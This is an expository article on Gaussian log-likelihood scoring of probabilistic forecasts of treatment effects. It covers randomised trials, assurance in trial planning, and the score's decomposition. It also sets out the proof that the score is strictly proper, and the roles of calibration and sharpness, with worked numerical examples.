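# Gaussian log-likelihood scoring of predicted treatment effects

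## Treatment effects and probabilistic forecasts of them

Gaussian log-likelihood scoring is a method of grading forecasts of experimental results. Before a trial of a drug or a teaching programme reports its findings, a forecaster predicts the size of the effect and estimates how far off that prediction could be. Once the result is known, the method combines it with those two numbers to give a single grade. *Predicting subgroup treatment effects for a new study* (Bornkamp, Zaoli and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in a contest inside the drug company Novartis.

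### Trials and the effects they report

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group or a control group, which gets a placebo, the usual care or nothing. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than luck could plausibly produce, the treatment is the likely cause. The treatment effect is the difference the treatment makes to an outcome, compared with the control condition.

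For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient responds to a drug or a pupil drops out of school, the effect is often measured as a risk difference, which is the percentage with the outcome in the treated group minus the percentage in the control group. For example, the FUTURE 3 trial tested the drug secukinumab in psoriatic arthritis, an inflammatory joint disease. One of its outcomes was ACR50, which a patient meets when the tender joint count, the swollen joint count and at least three of five other measures all improve by at least half. *Efficacy and safety of secukinumab administration by autoinjector* reports that 34.5% of patients on the higher dose, 18.8% on the lower dose and 8.8% on placebo met ACR50 after 24 weeks. The risk difference is therefore 25.7 percentage points for the higher dose and 10 points for the lower dose.

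"Risk" here means probability, even when the outcome is welcome. The same risk difference can matter a great deal or hardly at all. For example, an increase of two percentage points could take a risk from 58% to 60% or triple it from 1% to 3%, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials.

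Other outcomes are quantities, such as a reading score or the total on a depression questionnaire. The difference between group averages is then in the units of one particular test, and a reader who does not know the test cannot tell whether three points is a lot. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how widely individual participants differ from one another. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. This standardised effect lets a forecaster compare trials that used different tests, but Higgins and colleagues point out that the divisor depends on who took part. Among pupils whose scores have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same 3-point gain is an effect of 0.3.

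A forecast question has to make the scale of the effect clear. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results, has a sample question about a training programme for teachers. Forecasters predict the difference between the treated and control groups in the percentage of respondents who dropped out of school, and they are given the control group's mean and standard deviation for reference.

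No trial reveals the treatment effect itself. What a trial reports is an observed effect, an estimate from the particular people who happened to enrol and the particular way chance divided them. Had the FUTURE 3 researchers repeated their trial with new patients, they would have found something other than 25.7 points. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance error. For a risk difference between two groups it is approximately

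standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ],

where p₁ and p₀ are the proportions with the outcome in the treated and control groups and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in them. FUTURE 3 had about 135 patients per arm. With 34.5% and 8.8% the formula gives roughly 4.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 16 to 35 points. So a trial that left little doubt that the drug worked still left the size of the benefit uncertain by a factor of two.

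Larger trials have smaller standard errors, but halving the error takes four times as many patients. The standard deviation of the outcome measures how much people differ, so it does not shrink as a trial recruits more of them. On the standardised scale, a trial with two groups of 200 has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations, half the 0.2 effect in the reading example. Chance error of that size is a large part of what a forecaster has to account for.

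### A forecast as a curve

The forecasts considered here consist of two numbers, a predicted effect and a predicted standard deviation. The standard deviation is needed because a prediction of 20 percentage points does not by itself indicate whether an effect of 12 would surprise the forecaster. Together, the two numbers define a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve centred on the predicted effect, with its width set by the predicted standard deviation.

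The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the result falls between them. About 68% of the area lies within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two (more exactly, 1.96). A forecast of 20 points with a standard deviation of 5 therefore gives about a 68% chance that the observed effect lands between 15 and 25, and a 95% chance that it lands between roughly 10 and 30. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre, from 13.6 to 26.4.

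The height of the curve at a given value is its density there. Density shows how concentrated the forecaster's probability is around that value, but it is not itself a probability. The total area under the curve is always one, so a narrow curve has to be tall. Halving the standard deviation doubles the height at the centre and leaves much less probability in the tails.

### Calibration and sharpness

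Calibration is one of two respects in which these forecasts can be good or bad. It is the agreement between the stated uncertainty and the errors that occur. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for fifty trials and forty of the results fall inside, the coverage matches the stated 80%. If only twenty-seven do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if forty-nine do, the intervals were wider than they needed to be. One trial is very weak evidence about calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss the result one time in five.

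Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is. A prediction of 20 points with a standard deviation of 3 is sharper than one of 20 points with a standard deviation of 8, and we can tell this before the trial enrolls any patients. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

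Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. Each round draws a hidden state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, with the same standard deviation. An ideal forecaster knows the state and submits the distribution the outcome is drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always submits the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. Both are calibrated in the sense used here, and 80% of outcomes fall inside each forecaster's 80% intervals. But the ideal forecaster's intervals are 2.6 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's are 3.6 units wide.

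The equivalent in medicine would be a forecaster who predicts the average effect of past trials, with their usual spread, for every new trial. These forecasts could be calibrated for years without helping anyone choose between two drugs.

### Contests, and why they ask for a standard deviation

Much of the progress in predictive computing has come from competitions that follow the common task framework. Bornkamp and colleagues list its three elements as a common task, shared data and a standard evaluation. Answers are ranked by a rule set in advance, and the organisers withhold the final test data from competitors. Well-known examples are ImageNet, for image recognition, and CASP, for protein structure prediction.

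Such contests become less useful over time. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, once a standard test of image classification, which researchers replaced with harder datasets after even fairly simple programs had surpassed human performance on it. Trials that have not yet reported are a renewable source of test questions, and nobody can have tuned a method to results that do not exist yet. The drawback is that each trial measures the treatment effect with chance error.

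In the Novartis contest, teams studied four completed trials of secukinumab, including FUTURE 3, and predicted the effect in a fifth whose data they could not see. A much larger contest in social science, the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, is due to open in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes for its pilot. It is run with research teams from Stanford and other institutions. Entrants will receive the pre-analysis plans of trials still under way, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance, and will submit a probabilistic forecast for each outcome. The organisers say the score will reflect both accuracy and calibration, but they have not yet published the rule.

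Bornkamp and colleagues want forecasters to give a standard deviation as well as a predicted effect, because a company needs both numbers to plan its next trial. Organisers could instead ask for the predicted effect alone and rank people by how close they came. The Social Science Prediction Platform already recommends forecasts as an input to power calculations, which researchers use to choose the size of a trial. Power is the probability that a trial succeeds if the treatment effect has one particular value. The weakness of the calculation is that researchers have to assume this value, because nobody knows it.

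Assurance is the answer that O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, develop. It is the power averaged over everything the treatment effect might be, with each possible value weighted by its probability:

assurance = ∫ P(success | effect) × f(effect) d(effect),

where f is the probability density that the planner assigns to the treatment effect before the trial. A computer can do the sum by brute force. In the procedure that *Assurance Methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect* (2023) sets out, it draws an effect from the forecast, simulates a trial with that effect, repeats this many times and counts the share of simulated trials that succeed. The sponsor decides what counts as success. The vocabulary is loose, and *Rethinking Probability of Success as Bayes Utility* notes that "probability of success" can refer to power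 at a single assumed effect or to the average.

A hypothetical example shows why a forecast's standard deviation matters. A company plans a trial with 400 patients per arm. If about 20% of patients respond on the drug and 10% on placebo, the standard error of the estimated effect is 2.5 percentage points. The company will call the trial a success if the observed effect exceeds 4.9 points, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero. Two forecasters both expect a treatment effect of 10 points, but one has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other has a standard deviation of 6.

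A power calculation uses only the expected effect of 10 points, so it gives 98% for both forecasters. Assurance also includes the forecaster's uncertainty about the treatment effect. This uncertainty is independent of the trial's chance error, so their standard deviations add as squares. The total is √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2 points for the first forecaster and √(6² + 2.5²) = 6.5 for the second. The threshold for success is 5.1 points below the expected effect, which is 1.59 standard deviations for the first forecaster and 0.78 for the second. Assurance is therefore 94% for the first and 78% for the second.

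| Forecast of the treatment effect | Assurance, 400 patients per arm | Assurance, 1,600 patients per arm | Limit as the trial grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, standard deviation 2 | 94% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 points, standard deviation 6 | 78% | 89% | 95% |

The last column illustrates a point from Ren and Oakley (2014), *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*. A sponsor can raise power as close to 100% as it likes by recruiting more patients, but assurance cannot exceed the probability that the treatment works at all. The second forecaster gives a 5% chance that the effect is zero or harmful, so assurance under that forecast cannot exceed 95%, however many patients the sponsor recruits.

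A wider forecast can raise the assurance. If both forecasters had expected 4 points, which is below the bar, the assurance would have been 39% with the smaller standard deviation and 44% with the larger, because success would then depend on the drug turning out better than expected. A standard deviation does harm when it misstates the forecaster's real doubt. If the second forecaster had reported a standard deviation of 2 to look expert, the company would have put the risk of failure at 6% when the forecaster's own beliefs implied 22%.

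A contest meant to give planners usable numbers therefore needs a score that depends on the standard deviation as well as the predicted effect. The Gaussian log score is the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's normal curve at the effect the trial later reports. A narrow curve scores higher than a wide one when the result falls close to its centre, but scores much lower when the result is many of the narrow curve's standard deviations away.

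## How the score is calculated

For a forecast with predicted standard deviation σ, the density of the normal curve at the observed effect is

density = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp[ −(observed − predicted)² / (2σ²) ].

Taking the natural logarithm gives the Gaussian log score S, which is a sum of three terms:

S = −½ log(2π) − log σ − ½ (observed − predicted)² / σ².

Bornkamp and colleagues used exactly this formula to score the predicted effects in the Novartis contest, and gave the teams the scoring code in advance. The general idea is to grade a forecast by the logarithm of the density it gave to the outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces this idea to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good.

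### The three terms

The first term, −½ log(2π), is always −0.92, so it cannot change how forecasters rank. It comes from the requirement that the total area under the curve equal one.

The second term, −log σ, favours narrow forecasts. Each halving of σ adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score.

The third term penalises prediction error. It is half the square of the standardised error z, which is the observed effect minus the predicted effect, divided by σ. The penalty is 0.5 for a result one predicted standard deviation from the predicted effect, 2 for a result two away, and 4.5 for a result three away. Halving σ doubles z and so quadruples this penalty. The 0.69 gained from halving σ outweighs the extra penalty only if the observed effect is within 0.68 times the original σ of the predicted effect.

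Only the penalty depends on the result. Oelrich and Villani (2024) split the score the same way in *Modeling local predictive ability with power-transformed Gaussian process regression*, treating everything before the penalty as known from the forecast. A forecaster can therefore calculate the highest possible score before the trial result is known, and the result can only lower it.

### One result and four standard deviations

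Suppose a forecaster predicts that a reading programme will have an effect of 0.30 on the standardised scale. The trial reports 0.20, so the forecast was 0.10 too high. Given this error, the score depends on the σ the forecaster submitted.

| Predicted standard deviation σ | −log σ | Standardised error z | Penalty ½z² | Score S | Density at the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.51 | −3.33 | 5.56 | −2.97 | 0.05 |
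| 0.08 | 2.53 | −1.25 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 2.28 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.42 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 1.47 |

For example, if σ = 0.08, the standardised error is −0.10/0.08 = −1.25 and half its square is 0.78. The score is then −0.92 + 2.53 − 0.78 = 0.83.

The forecaster with σ = 0.03 could have scored up to 2.59, the highest maximum of the four, but lost 5.56 because the result was more than three standard deviations from the prediction. With σ = 0.25, the miss barely lowered the score, but the maximum was only 0.47. The middle two scores differ by 0.06, although one standard deviation is a quarter larger than the other. The score changes slowly with σ near its peak, so a forecaster does not need to get σ exactly right.

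### The best standard deviation in hindsight

The peak in this example is at σ = 0.10, which is also the size of the miss. This is no accident. Write d for the size of the miss, hold it fixed, and differentiate the score with respect to σ:

dS/dσ = −1/σ + d²/σ³.

The derivative is zero when σ = d. It is positive for smaller σ and negative for larger σ, so this is the maximum. Once the result is known, the best σ is the distance between the predicted and observed effects.

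Setting σ too small lowers the score more than setting it too large by the same factor. When σ is half the size of the miss, the score is 0.81 below its maximum, and when σ is twice the size of the miss, the score is 0.32 below. At a factor of three, the losses are 2.90 and 0.65.

No forecaster can aim for this maximum, because nobody knows the size of the miss in advance. To know that it would be 0.10, the forecaster in the example would have had to know that the result would be exactly 0.20 or exactly 0.40. A forecaster who also knew the direction of the miss would simply have predicted the result. The miss would then be zero, and the score would have no maximum, because it grows without limit as σ shrinks.

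A forecaster can estimate how large such misses usually are. If the same σ is used for many trials, the same calculus gives a best σ² equal to the average squared miss. If σ varies from trial to trial, the best single factor by which to multiply every σ, in hindsight, is the square root of the average squared standardised error.

Gneiting and Raftery show such a correction with 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, each paired with a forecast made 48 hours ahead. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. Gneiting and Raftery centred a normal curve on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to the spread of the runs times a factor r. The average log score was highest at r = 2.41. By the calculus above, the typical standardised error was therefore 2.41 when the raw spread served as σ,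 so the five runs differed from each other far less than they differed from the observed pressure. A forecaster with a long record could widen the next forecasts in the same way, but could not reliably predict the size of the next miss from a single one.

### What the number means

A Gaussian log-likelihood score can be positive, unlike the log score of a yes-or-no or win-draw-lose forecast. In a football example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a forecaster who gives Brazil a 55% chance of winning scores log 0.55 = −0.60 when Brazil wins. The best possible score there is zero, because probabilities cannot exceed one. The Gaussian score is the log of a density, which can exceed one and often does on the standardised scale. A score of zero means only that the density was one at the result.

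The zero point therefore depends on the units. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the forecast of 0.30 with σ = 0.10 becomes 4.5 points with σ = 1.5, and the result becomes 3 points. The standardised error is still −1, but −log σ falls by log 15, or 2.71, so the score drops from 0.88 to −1.82. The other three scores drop by the same amount, so the differences between the scores don't change. Converting proportions to percentage points would lower every score by log 100, or 4.61.

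Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a single score is almost meaningless without another to compare it with. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two predicted densities at the observed result. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat means that the higher-scoring prediction gave the result e ≈ 2.72 times the density. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a lead of one bit means twice the density. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

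We can also read the ratio as a comparison of ordinary probabilities. A reported effect of 0.20 is rounded, so it stands for any value from 0.195 to 0.205, and the probability of a band this narrow is roughly its width times the density. The band's probability was about 2.4% under the forecast with σ = 0.10, about 1.5% under the one with σ = 0.25, and about 0.05% under the one with σ = 0.03. The first forecast therefore scores 0.50 nats higher than the second, a probability ratio of 1.6, and 3.85 nats higher than the third, a ratio of 47. MacKay also gives a betting interpretation, in which a lead of one nat over the bookmaker multiplies a gambler's bankroll by 2.72 if the gambler stakes the optimal share of it on each bet.

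Du proves that these differences stay the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale, including a nonlinear one such as taking the logarithm of a risk ratio. The change multiplies both densities by the same factor, which depends only on the result, so the factor cancels. This holds only if the organisers convert the forecasters' densities along with the result. A normal density for a ratio is no longer normal after it is converted to the logarithmic scale. If the organisers instead ask for a mean and a standard deviation on that scale, forecasters submit a different family of densities, and the ranking may change.

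### Adding scores over trials

A contest usually covers several trials, and the natural total is the sum of the scores. If a forecaster regards the results as independent, the joint likelihood, which is the density the forecaster gave to the whole set of results, is the product of the separate densities. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the total score is the log of the joint likelihood. According to MacKay, only the log score gives independent events the same total whether we score them separately or together.

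For example, two forecasters always submit identical predicted effects, but one uses σ = 0.10 and the other uses σ = 0.03. The first trial is the reading programme, and in the next two trials the predicted effects are off by only 0.02 and 0.01.

| Size of the miss | Score with σ = 0.10 | Score with σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.88 | −2.97 |
| 0.02 | 1.36 | 2.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.38 | 2.53 |
| Total | 3.63 | 1.93 |

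The narrow forecaster scores higher on two of the three trials but still totals 1.70 nats less, which means its joint density for the results is about five and a half times lower. Even a perfect prediction gains this forecaster only log(0.10/0.03) = 1.20 nats on the other, so it needs at least four very close predictions to make up its loss on the first trial.

According to Gneiting and Raftery, the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. If one of the two forecasters is certain to have the right distributions, and both were equally likely to at the start, the odds are now about 5.5 to 1 in favour of the forecaster with the wider distributions. In practice both are probably somewhat wrong, so the odds are hard to take literally.

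Independence can fail when two results share a placebo group, as the two doses in FUTURE 3 did. If the placebo patients happened to do badly, both observed effects were too high. Independence can also fail when a forecaster is too optimistic about a drug in general and so misses in the same direction in every trial of it. We can still add the scores in these cases, but the sum is no longer the log of the forecaster's joint density. To calculate that, the forecaster would also have to state how the results are correlated. However, if the trials report one after another and the forecaster uses the earlier results in each new forecast, the sum is a joint log density even for related trials.

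Dividing the total by the number of trials gives an average score, which is easier to read but doesn't show how many trials it is based on. An average lead of only 0.1 nats adds up to 5 nats over 50 trials, which is a density ratio of 148.

Totals and averages are directly comparable only if everyone forecasts the same trials, because some trials are easier to predict than others. The arbitrary zero point makes the problem worse. If a contest gives zero for a missing forecast, the choice of units can determine whether skipping a trial helps or hurts. A forecaster who skipped the reading trial instead of forecasting it with σ = 0.10 would lose 0.88 on the standardised scale, but would avoid a score of −1.82 in test points.

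### Signs and other names

Many authors reverse the sign, so that lower is better. Higher is better in Gneiting and Raftery's version, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most of the more recent literature uses the opposite convention. Both remain in use, with higher scores better in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) and lower scores better in *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026).

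The name also varies by field. Statisticians call the score the log predictive density or the log-likelihood, and Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) use both terms in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*. "Likelihood" is the usual word when the data are fixed and the analyst varies the mean and standard deviation to find the best fit. This method is called maximum likelihood, and the hindsight calculation above is an example. Multiplying the log-likelihood by −2 gives the deviance. Meteorologists call the negative of the log score the ignorance score, and Du computes it in bits. Lindgren (2026) notes in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that, for normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, z² + log σ², is twice the negative log score, minus log(2π).

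In machine learning, the usual name is Gaussian negative log-likelihood, and programmers use it to train neural networks that output both a mean and a variance. *GaussianNLLLoss*, a function in the widely used software library PyTorch, omits the constant term by default. It also replaces any variance below 0.000001 with that value, so the minimum standard deviation is 0.001.

The same two forecasts of the reading programme therefore produce quite different numbers:

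| Version | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.25 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log score | 0.88 | 0.39 | higher |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.88 | −0.39 | lower |
| Negative log-likelihood, PyTorch default | −1.80 | −1.31 | lower |
| Ignorance score in bits | −1.27 | −0.56 | lower |
| Deviance | −1.77 | −0.77 | lower |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | −3.61 | −2.61 | lower |

The forecast with σ = 0.10 scores better under all six versions. Before comparing published scores, readers need to check the sign, the constant, the multiplier, the base of the logarithm and the units of the effect.

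## Why honest means and standard deviations score best on average

A forecaster chooses both the predicted effect and σ, and could report numbers they don't believe. Gneiting illustrates the problem with an adviser who predicts some quantity for a company. The company expects the adviser's best assessment, but it can rely on getting it only if no other report has a better expected score.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it meets this condition. Let Q be the distribution the forecaster believes the result will follow, and let S(P, Q) be the expected score, under that belief, of reporting P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

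According to Waghmare and Ziegel, in 1950 Glenn Brier became the first to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not "play" by reporting dishonestly. They credit the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea to Good's 1952 paper, and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

### Plausible rules that reward false certainty

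Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Lindgren gives the example of a rule that penalizes both error and vagueness by adding the predicted variance σ² to the squared miss. A forecaster who believes the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, but reports μ and σ, expects a penalty of s² + (m − μ)² + σ². This is smallest at σ = 0, so every forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery point out the same flaw in the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians have used to compare fitted models.

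Using the density as the score, without the logarithm, also fails. If a forecaster has a normal belief and reports the honest mean, the expected density at the result is 1/√(2π(s² + σ²)), which again rises as σ shrinks to zero.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show the consequence in a simulation of 10,000 products, each with a lifetime made up of three random stages. Two of their forecasters know the lengths of the first two stages. The first forecaster uses the correct distribution for the last stage, while the second assumes half the correct mean and half the correct standard deviation. The average density at the actual lifetime was 0.50 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so ranking by density put the second ahead. Their average log scores were −0.99 and −1.29, which correctly put the first ahead.

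### The proof for a normal forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that the observed effect has mean m and standard deviation s, but reports μ and σ. The only part of the Gaussian log score that depends on chance is the squared distance between the observed effect and μ. Its expected value is s² + (m − μ)², the variance around m plus the squared gap between m and μ. Therefore

expected score = −½ log(2π) − log σ − [s² + (m − μ)²] / (2σ²).

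For an honest report, μ = m and σ = s, and this becomes −½ log(2π) − log s − ½. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the expected loss from misreporting:

expected loss = log(σ/s) + [s² + (m − μ)²] / (2σ²) − ½.

For any σ, the loss is smallest when μ = m. The loss is then ½(r − 1 − log r), where r = s²/σ². The curve log r touches the line r − 1 at r = 1 and lies below it everywhere else, so the loss is zero when σ = s and positive for every other σ.

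For example, a forecaster who believes that a reading programme's observed effect will be 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, expects to score 0.88 by reporting those numbers. Reporting σ = 0.05 lowers the expected score to 0.08, and reporting σ = 0.20 lowers it to 0.57.

Terms the forecaster cannot influence do not affect which report scores best on average. Organisers can therefore omit the constant term, change the units or subtract a rival's score on the same trial without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Lindgren shows that averages of proper scores are also proper, even when every trial has a different distribution.

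The expected loss is a case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If g is the density the forecaster believes in and f is the density they report, the divergence is

D = ∫ g(y) log[ g(y)/f(y) ] dy,

which is the average lead, in nats, of g over f when the results come from g. Putting two normal densities into the integral gives the loss formula above. The inequality from the proof covers the general case too. Since log(f/g) is never more than f/g − 1, and the average of f/g − 1 under g is at most zero, D cannot be negative. The log score is therefore strictly proper for densities of any shape, as long as the forecaster can report the whole density.

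If m and s describe the forecaster's belief, the formula measures the incentive to report that belief honestly. It also measures how much an inaccurate forecast lowers the expected score, whether or not the forecaster was sincere, if m and s instead describe the distribution that results come from. Lindgren concedes that people may object to the idea of a true distribution, and suggests treating it as the properly calibrated uncertainty of someone who makes the best use of the available observations.

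### Overconfidence costs more than underconfidence

The table shows how much score a forecaster loses by reporting the honest mean with the wrong standard deviation. The last two columns apply if the results follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

| Reported σ divided by honest s | Average loss in nats | Results inside the 80% intervals | Trials on which the misreport scores higher than honesty |
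|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.90 | 33% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | – |
| 1.25 | 0.04 | 89% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 99% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.65 | over 99.9% | 12% |

The average losses are the same as in the hindsight calculation for a single trial, because the expected squared miss, s², replaces the squared miss. They are asymmetric because the penalty for a miss grows like 1/σ² as σ shrinks, while the penalty for a wide forecast grows only like log σ.

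Propriety means that honest reports score best on average, but they don't score best on every trial, as the last column shows. A forecaster who reduces every σ by a fifth scores slightly higher than an honest forecaster with the same beliefs on 63% of trials, but loses more than the total gain on the other 37%. Misreporting could therefore be worthwhile in a contest that counted trials won or paid only the top entrant.

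For small errors the loss is close to the square of log(σ/s), so a 10% error in the standard deviation lowers the average score by only about 0.01 nats. Under this rule, a forecaster has a strong reason not to report half their real uncertainty, but hardly any reason to work out whether it is 0.10 or 0.11.

A forecaster who is unsure of s needs a somewhat larger σ, but the honest σ already includes that increase, so the asymmetry is no reason to pad it further. Suppose the forecaster thinks the right standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The variance of the overall belief is the average of the two squares, so its standard deviation is 0.112 rather than their average, 0.10. The honest report is therefore 0.112, and reporting a larger σ lowers the expected score.

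Misreporting the predicted effect also lowers the expected score. With the honest σ, moving μ half a standard deviation away from m lowers it by 0.125 nats, and moving μ a whole standard deviation lowers it by 0.5. A sponsor who wants to publish an optimistic prediction, one standard deviation too high, could cut the loss from 0.5 to 0.35 nats by also reporting a σ 1.41 times the honest one, which allows for the expected miss. The sponsor would still score worse on average than by reporting both numbers honestly.

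### Measuring miscalibration in a record of forecasts

Organisers cannot observe s. They can observe the standardised errors that a forecaster has accumulated, and the same formula then measures how much the forecaster lost by being too narrow or too wide. Let c² be the average squared standardised error over the record. Multiplying every σ by a factor k changes the average score by

−log k + ½c²(1 − 1/k²).

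The first part is the cost of wider forecasts and the second is the saving on misses. As in the hindsight calculation, the best factor is k = c, and the gain per forecast is then

gain = (c² − 1 − log c²)/2.

The gain is zero if c = 1, when the errors were on average as large as the forecaster stated. If the errors were typically twice the stated size (c = 2), doubling every σ would have gained 0.81 nats per forecast. If they were half the stated size, halving every σ would have gained 0.32. In Gneiting and Raftery's sea-level pressure forecasts, the best factor was 2.41. By the formula, multiplying the raw spread of the weather model's runs by this factor gains 1.52 nats per forecast, which raises the density at the observed pressure by a factor of 4.6 on geometric average.

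In a hypothetical record of eight trials, the standardised errors are 0.4, −1.1, 2.3, −0.6, 1.8, −2.9, 0.2 and 1.5. Their squares average 2.62, so c = √2.62 ≈ 1.62. Multiplying every forecast standard deviation by 1.62 would have raised the score by 0.33 nats per trial, or 2.6 nats in total.

Fitting the factor to the same results it is scored on nearly always produces some gain. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with normal errors, the total gain averages about half a nat, however long the record. The 2.6 nats here are well above that, but the one miss of −2.9 contributes 40% of the sum of squares, and without it c would be 1.34.

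In short records, c varies widely by chance. With eight trials, a calibrated forecaster's c falls between 0.52 and 1.48 in 95% of records. With fifty trials the range is 0.80 to 1.20, so the test can still miss a forecaster whose σ is 15% too small.

A large c can also come from bias. If most of the standardised errors have the same sign, the forecaster should shift the predicted effects before widening the standard deviations. The eight errors above have a mean of only 0.2, so bias explains little of the large c in that record.

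c can be close to 1 even when the individual forecasts are poor, because errors of different kinds can cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues included a forecaster with this problem in their simulation, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. The forecaster gives each task to one of three students at random. One student always predicts half a unit too high, another predicts half a unit too low, and the third predicts the correct mean but uses a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

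The resulting intervals have almost perfect coverage, with 50.9% of results inside the 50% intervals and 89.5% inside the 90% intervals. The average squared standardised error is 1.03, so rescaling every σ by one factor would gain less than a thousandth of a nat. The average log score was still only −1.52, against −1.41 for the ideal forecaster, who knew the hidden state. The formula gives the gain from rescaling every σ by the same factor, and other miscalibration can remain after that.

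### Why calibration alone does not win

If c = 1, the average penalty for misses is exactly ½, and the average score becomes

average score = −½ log(2π) − ½ − average of log σ.

Among forecasters who pass the rescaling test exactly, the score therefore depends only on how narrow the forecasts are. A forecaster who halves every σ while keeping c at 1 gains 0.69 nats per trial.

In the same simulation, the calibrated but vague climatological forecaster averaged −1.75, which is 0.34 nats per forecast below the ideal forecaster. In theory the gap is half the logarithm of 2, or 0.35, because the climatological variance is twice as large. Over fifty trials the gap would add up to about 17 nats, even though rescaling would help neither forecaster.

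Waghmare and Ziegel describe a general way to split the expected penalty under any proper rule into three parts:

expected penalty = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty is the penalty for the climatological forecast, and it reflects how hard the outcomes are to predict. Miscalibration is the added penalty for using the wrong distribution, given the information in the forecast. Discrimination is the reduction in the penalty from telling cases apart, after correcting any miscalibration. The climatological forecast has neither miscalibration nor discrimination.

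In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, discrimination grew with knowledge. One forecaster knew only the overall distribution of product lifetimes, a second also knew the length of the first stage, and a third knew the lengths of the first two. All three used their information perfectly and were calibrated. Their average log scores were −2.28, −1.86 and −0.99. This order is expected because, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who gains information and uses it optimally has a better expected score.

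The forecaster who halved the mean and standard deviation of the last stage scored −1.29, which is 0.57 nats better than the calibrated forecaster who knew only the first stage. Knowing more can therefore outweigh serious miscalibration. By the loss formula, a forecaster in Gneiting and colleagues' setting who knew the hidden state could report a σ of only 0.61 instead of 1 and still match the climatological forecaster, even though their 80% intervals would contain only 57% of the results.

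Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, describe the same trade-off in models fitted by optimising a proper score. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, the best-scoring version may be too sharp. Winning a contest therefore doesn't guarantee that planners can rely on the winner's standard deviations. They would also have to check how often results fell inside the winner's intervals. A correction such as multiplying every σ by c could make those forecasts more useful and improve their score.

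### Beliefs that are not normal

The derivation of the expected score used only the mean and variance of the forecaster's belief. So even if the belief is lopsided or has two peaks, the normal forecast with the best expected score is the one that reports the belief's mean and standard deviation. The only requirement is that the variance is finite. Otherwise, the expected score is minus infinity for every σ and can't be used to choose between forecasts.

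This result holds for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, a rescaled Gaussian log score that dates from 1999. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that this score distinguishes forecasts only by their mean and variance. The score is proper for beliefs of any shape with a finite variance, but not strictly proper, since many distributions share the same mean and variance.

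Waghmare and Ziegel add that no scoring rule can elicit a variance alone, although one can elicit a mean and a variance together. Squared errors average to the variance only if they are measured from the true mean. Contest organisers who want honest standard deviations therefore have to ask for predicted effects too.

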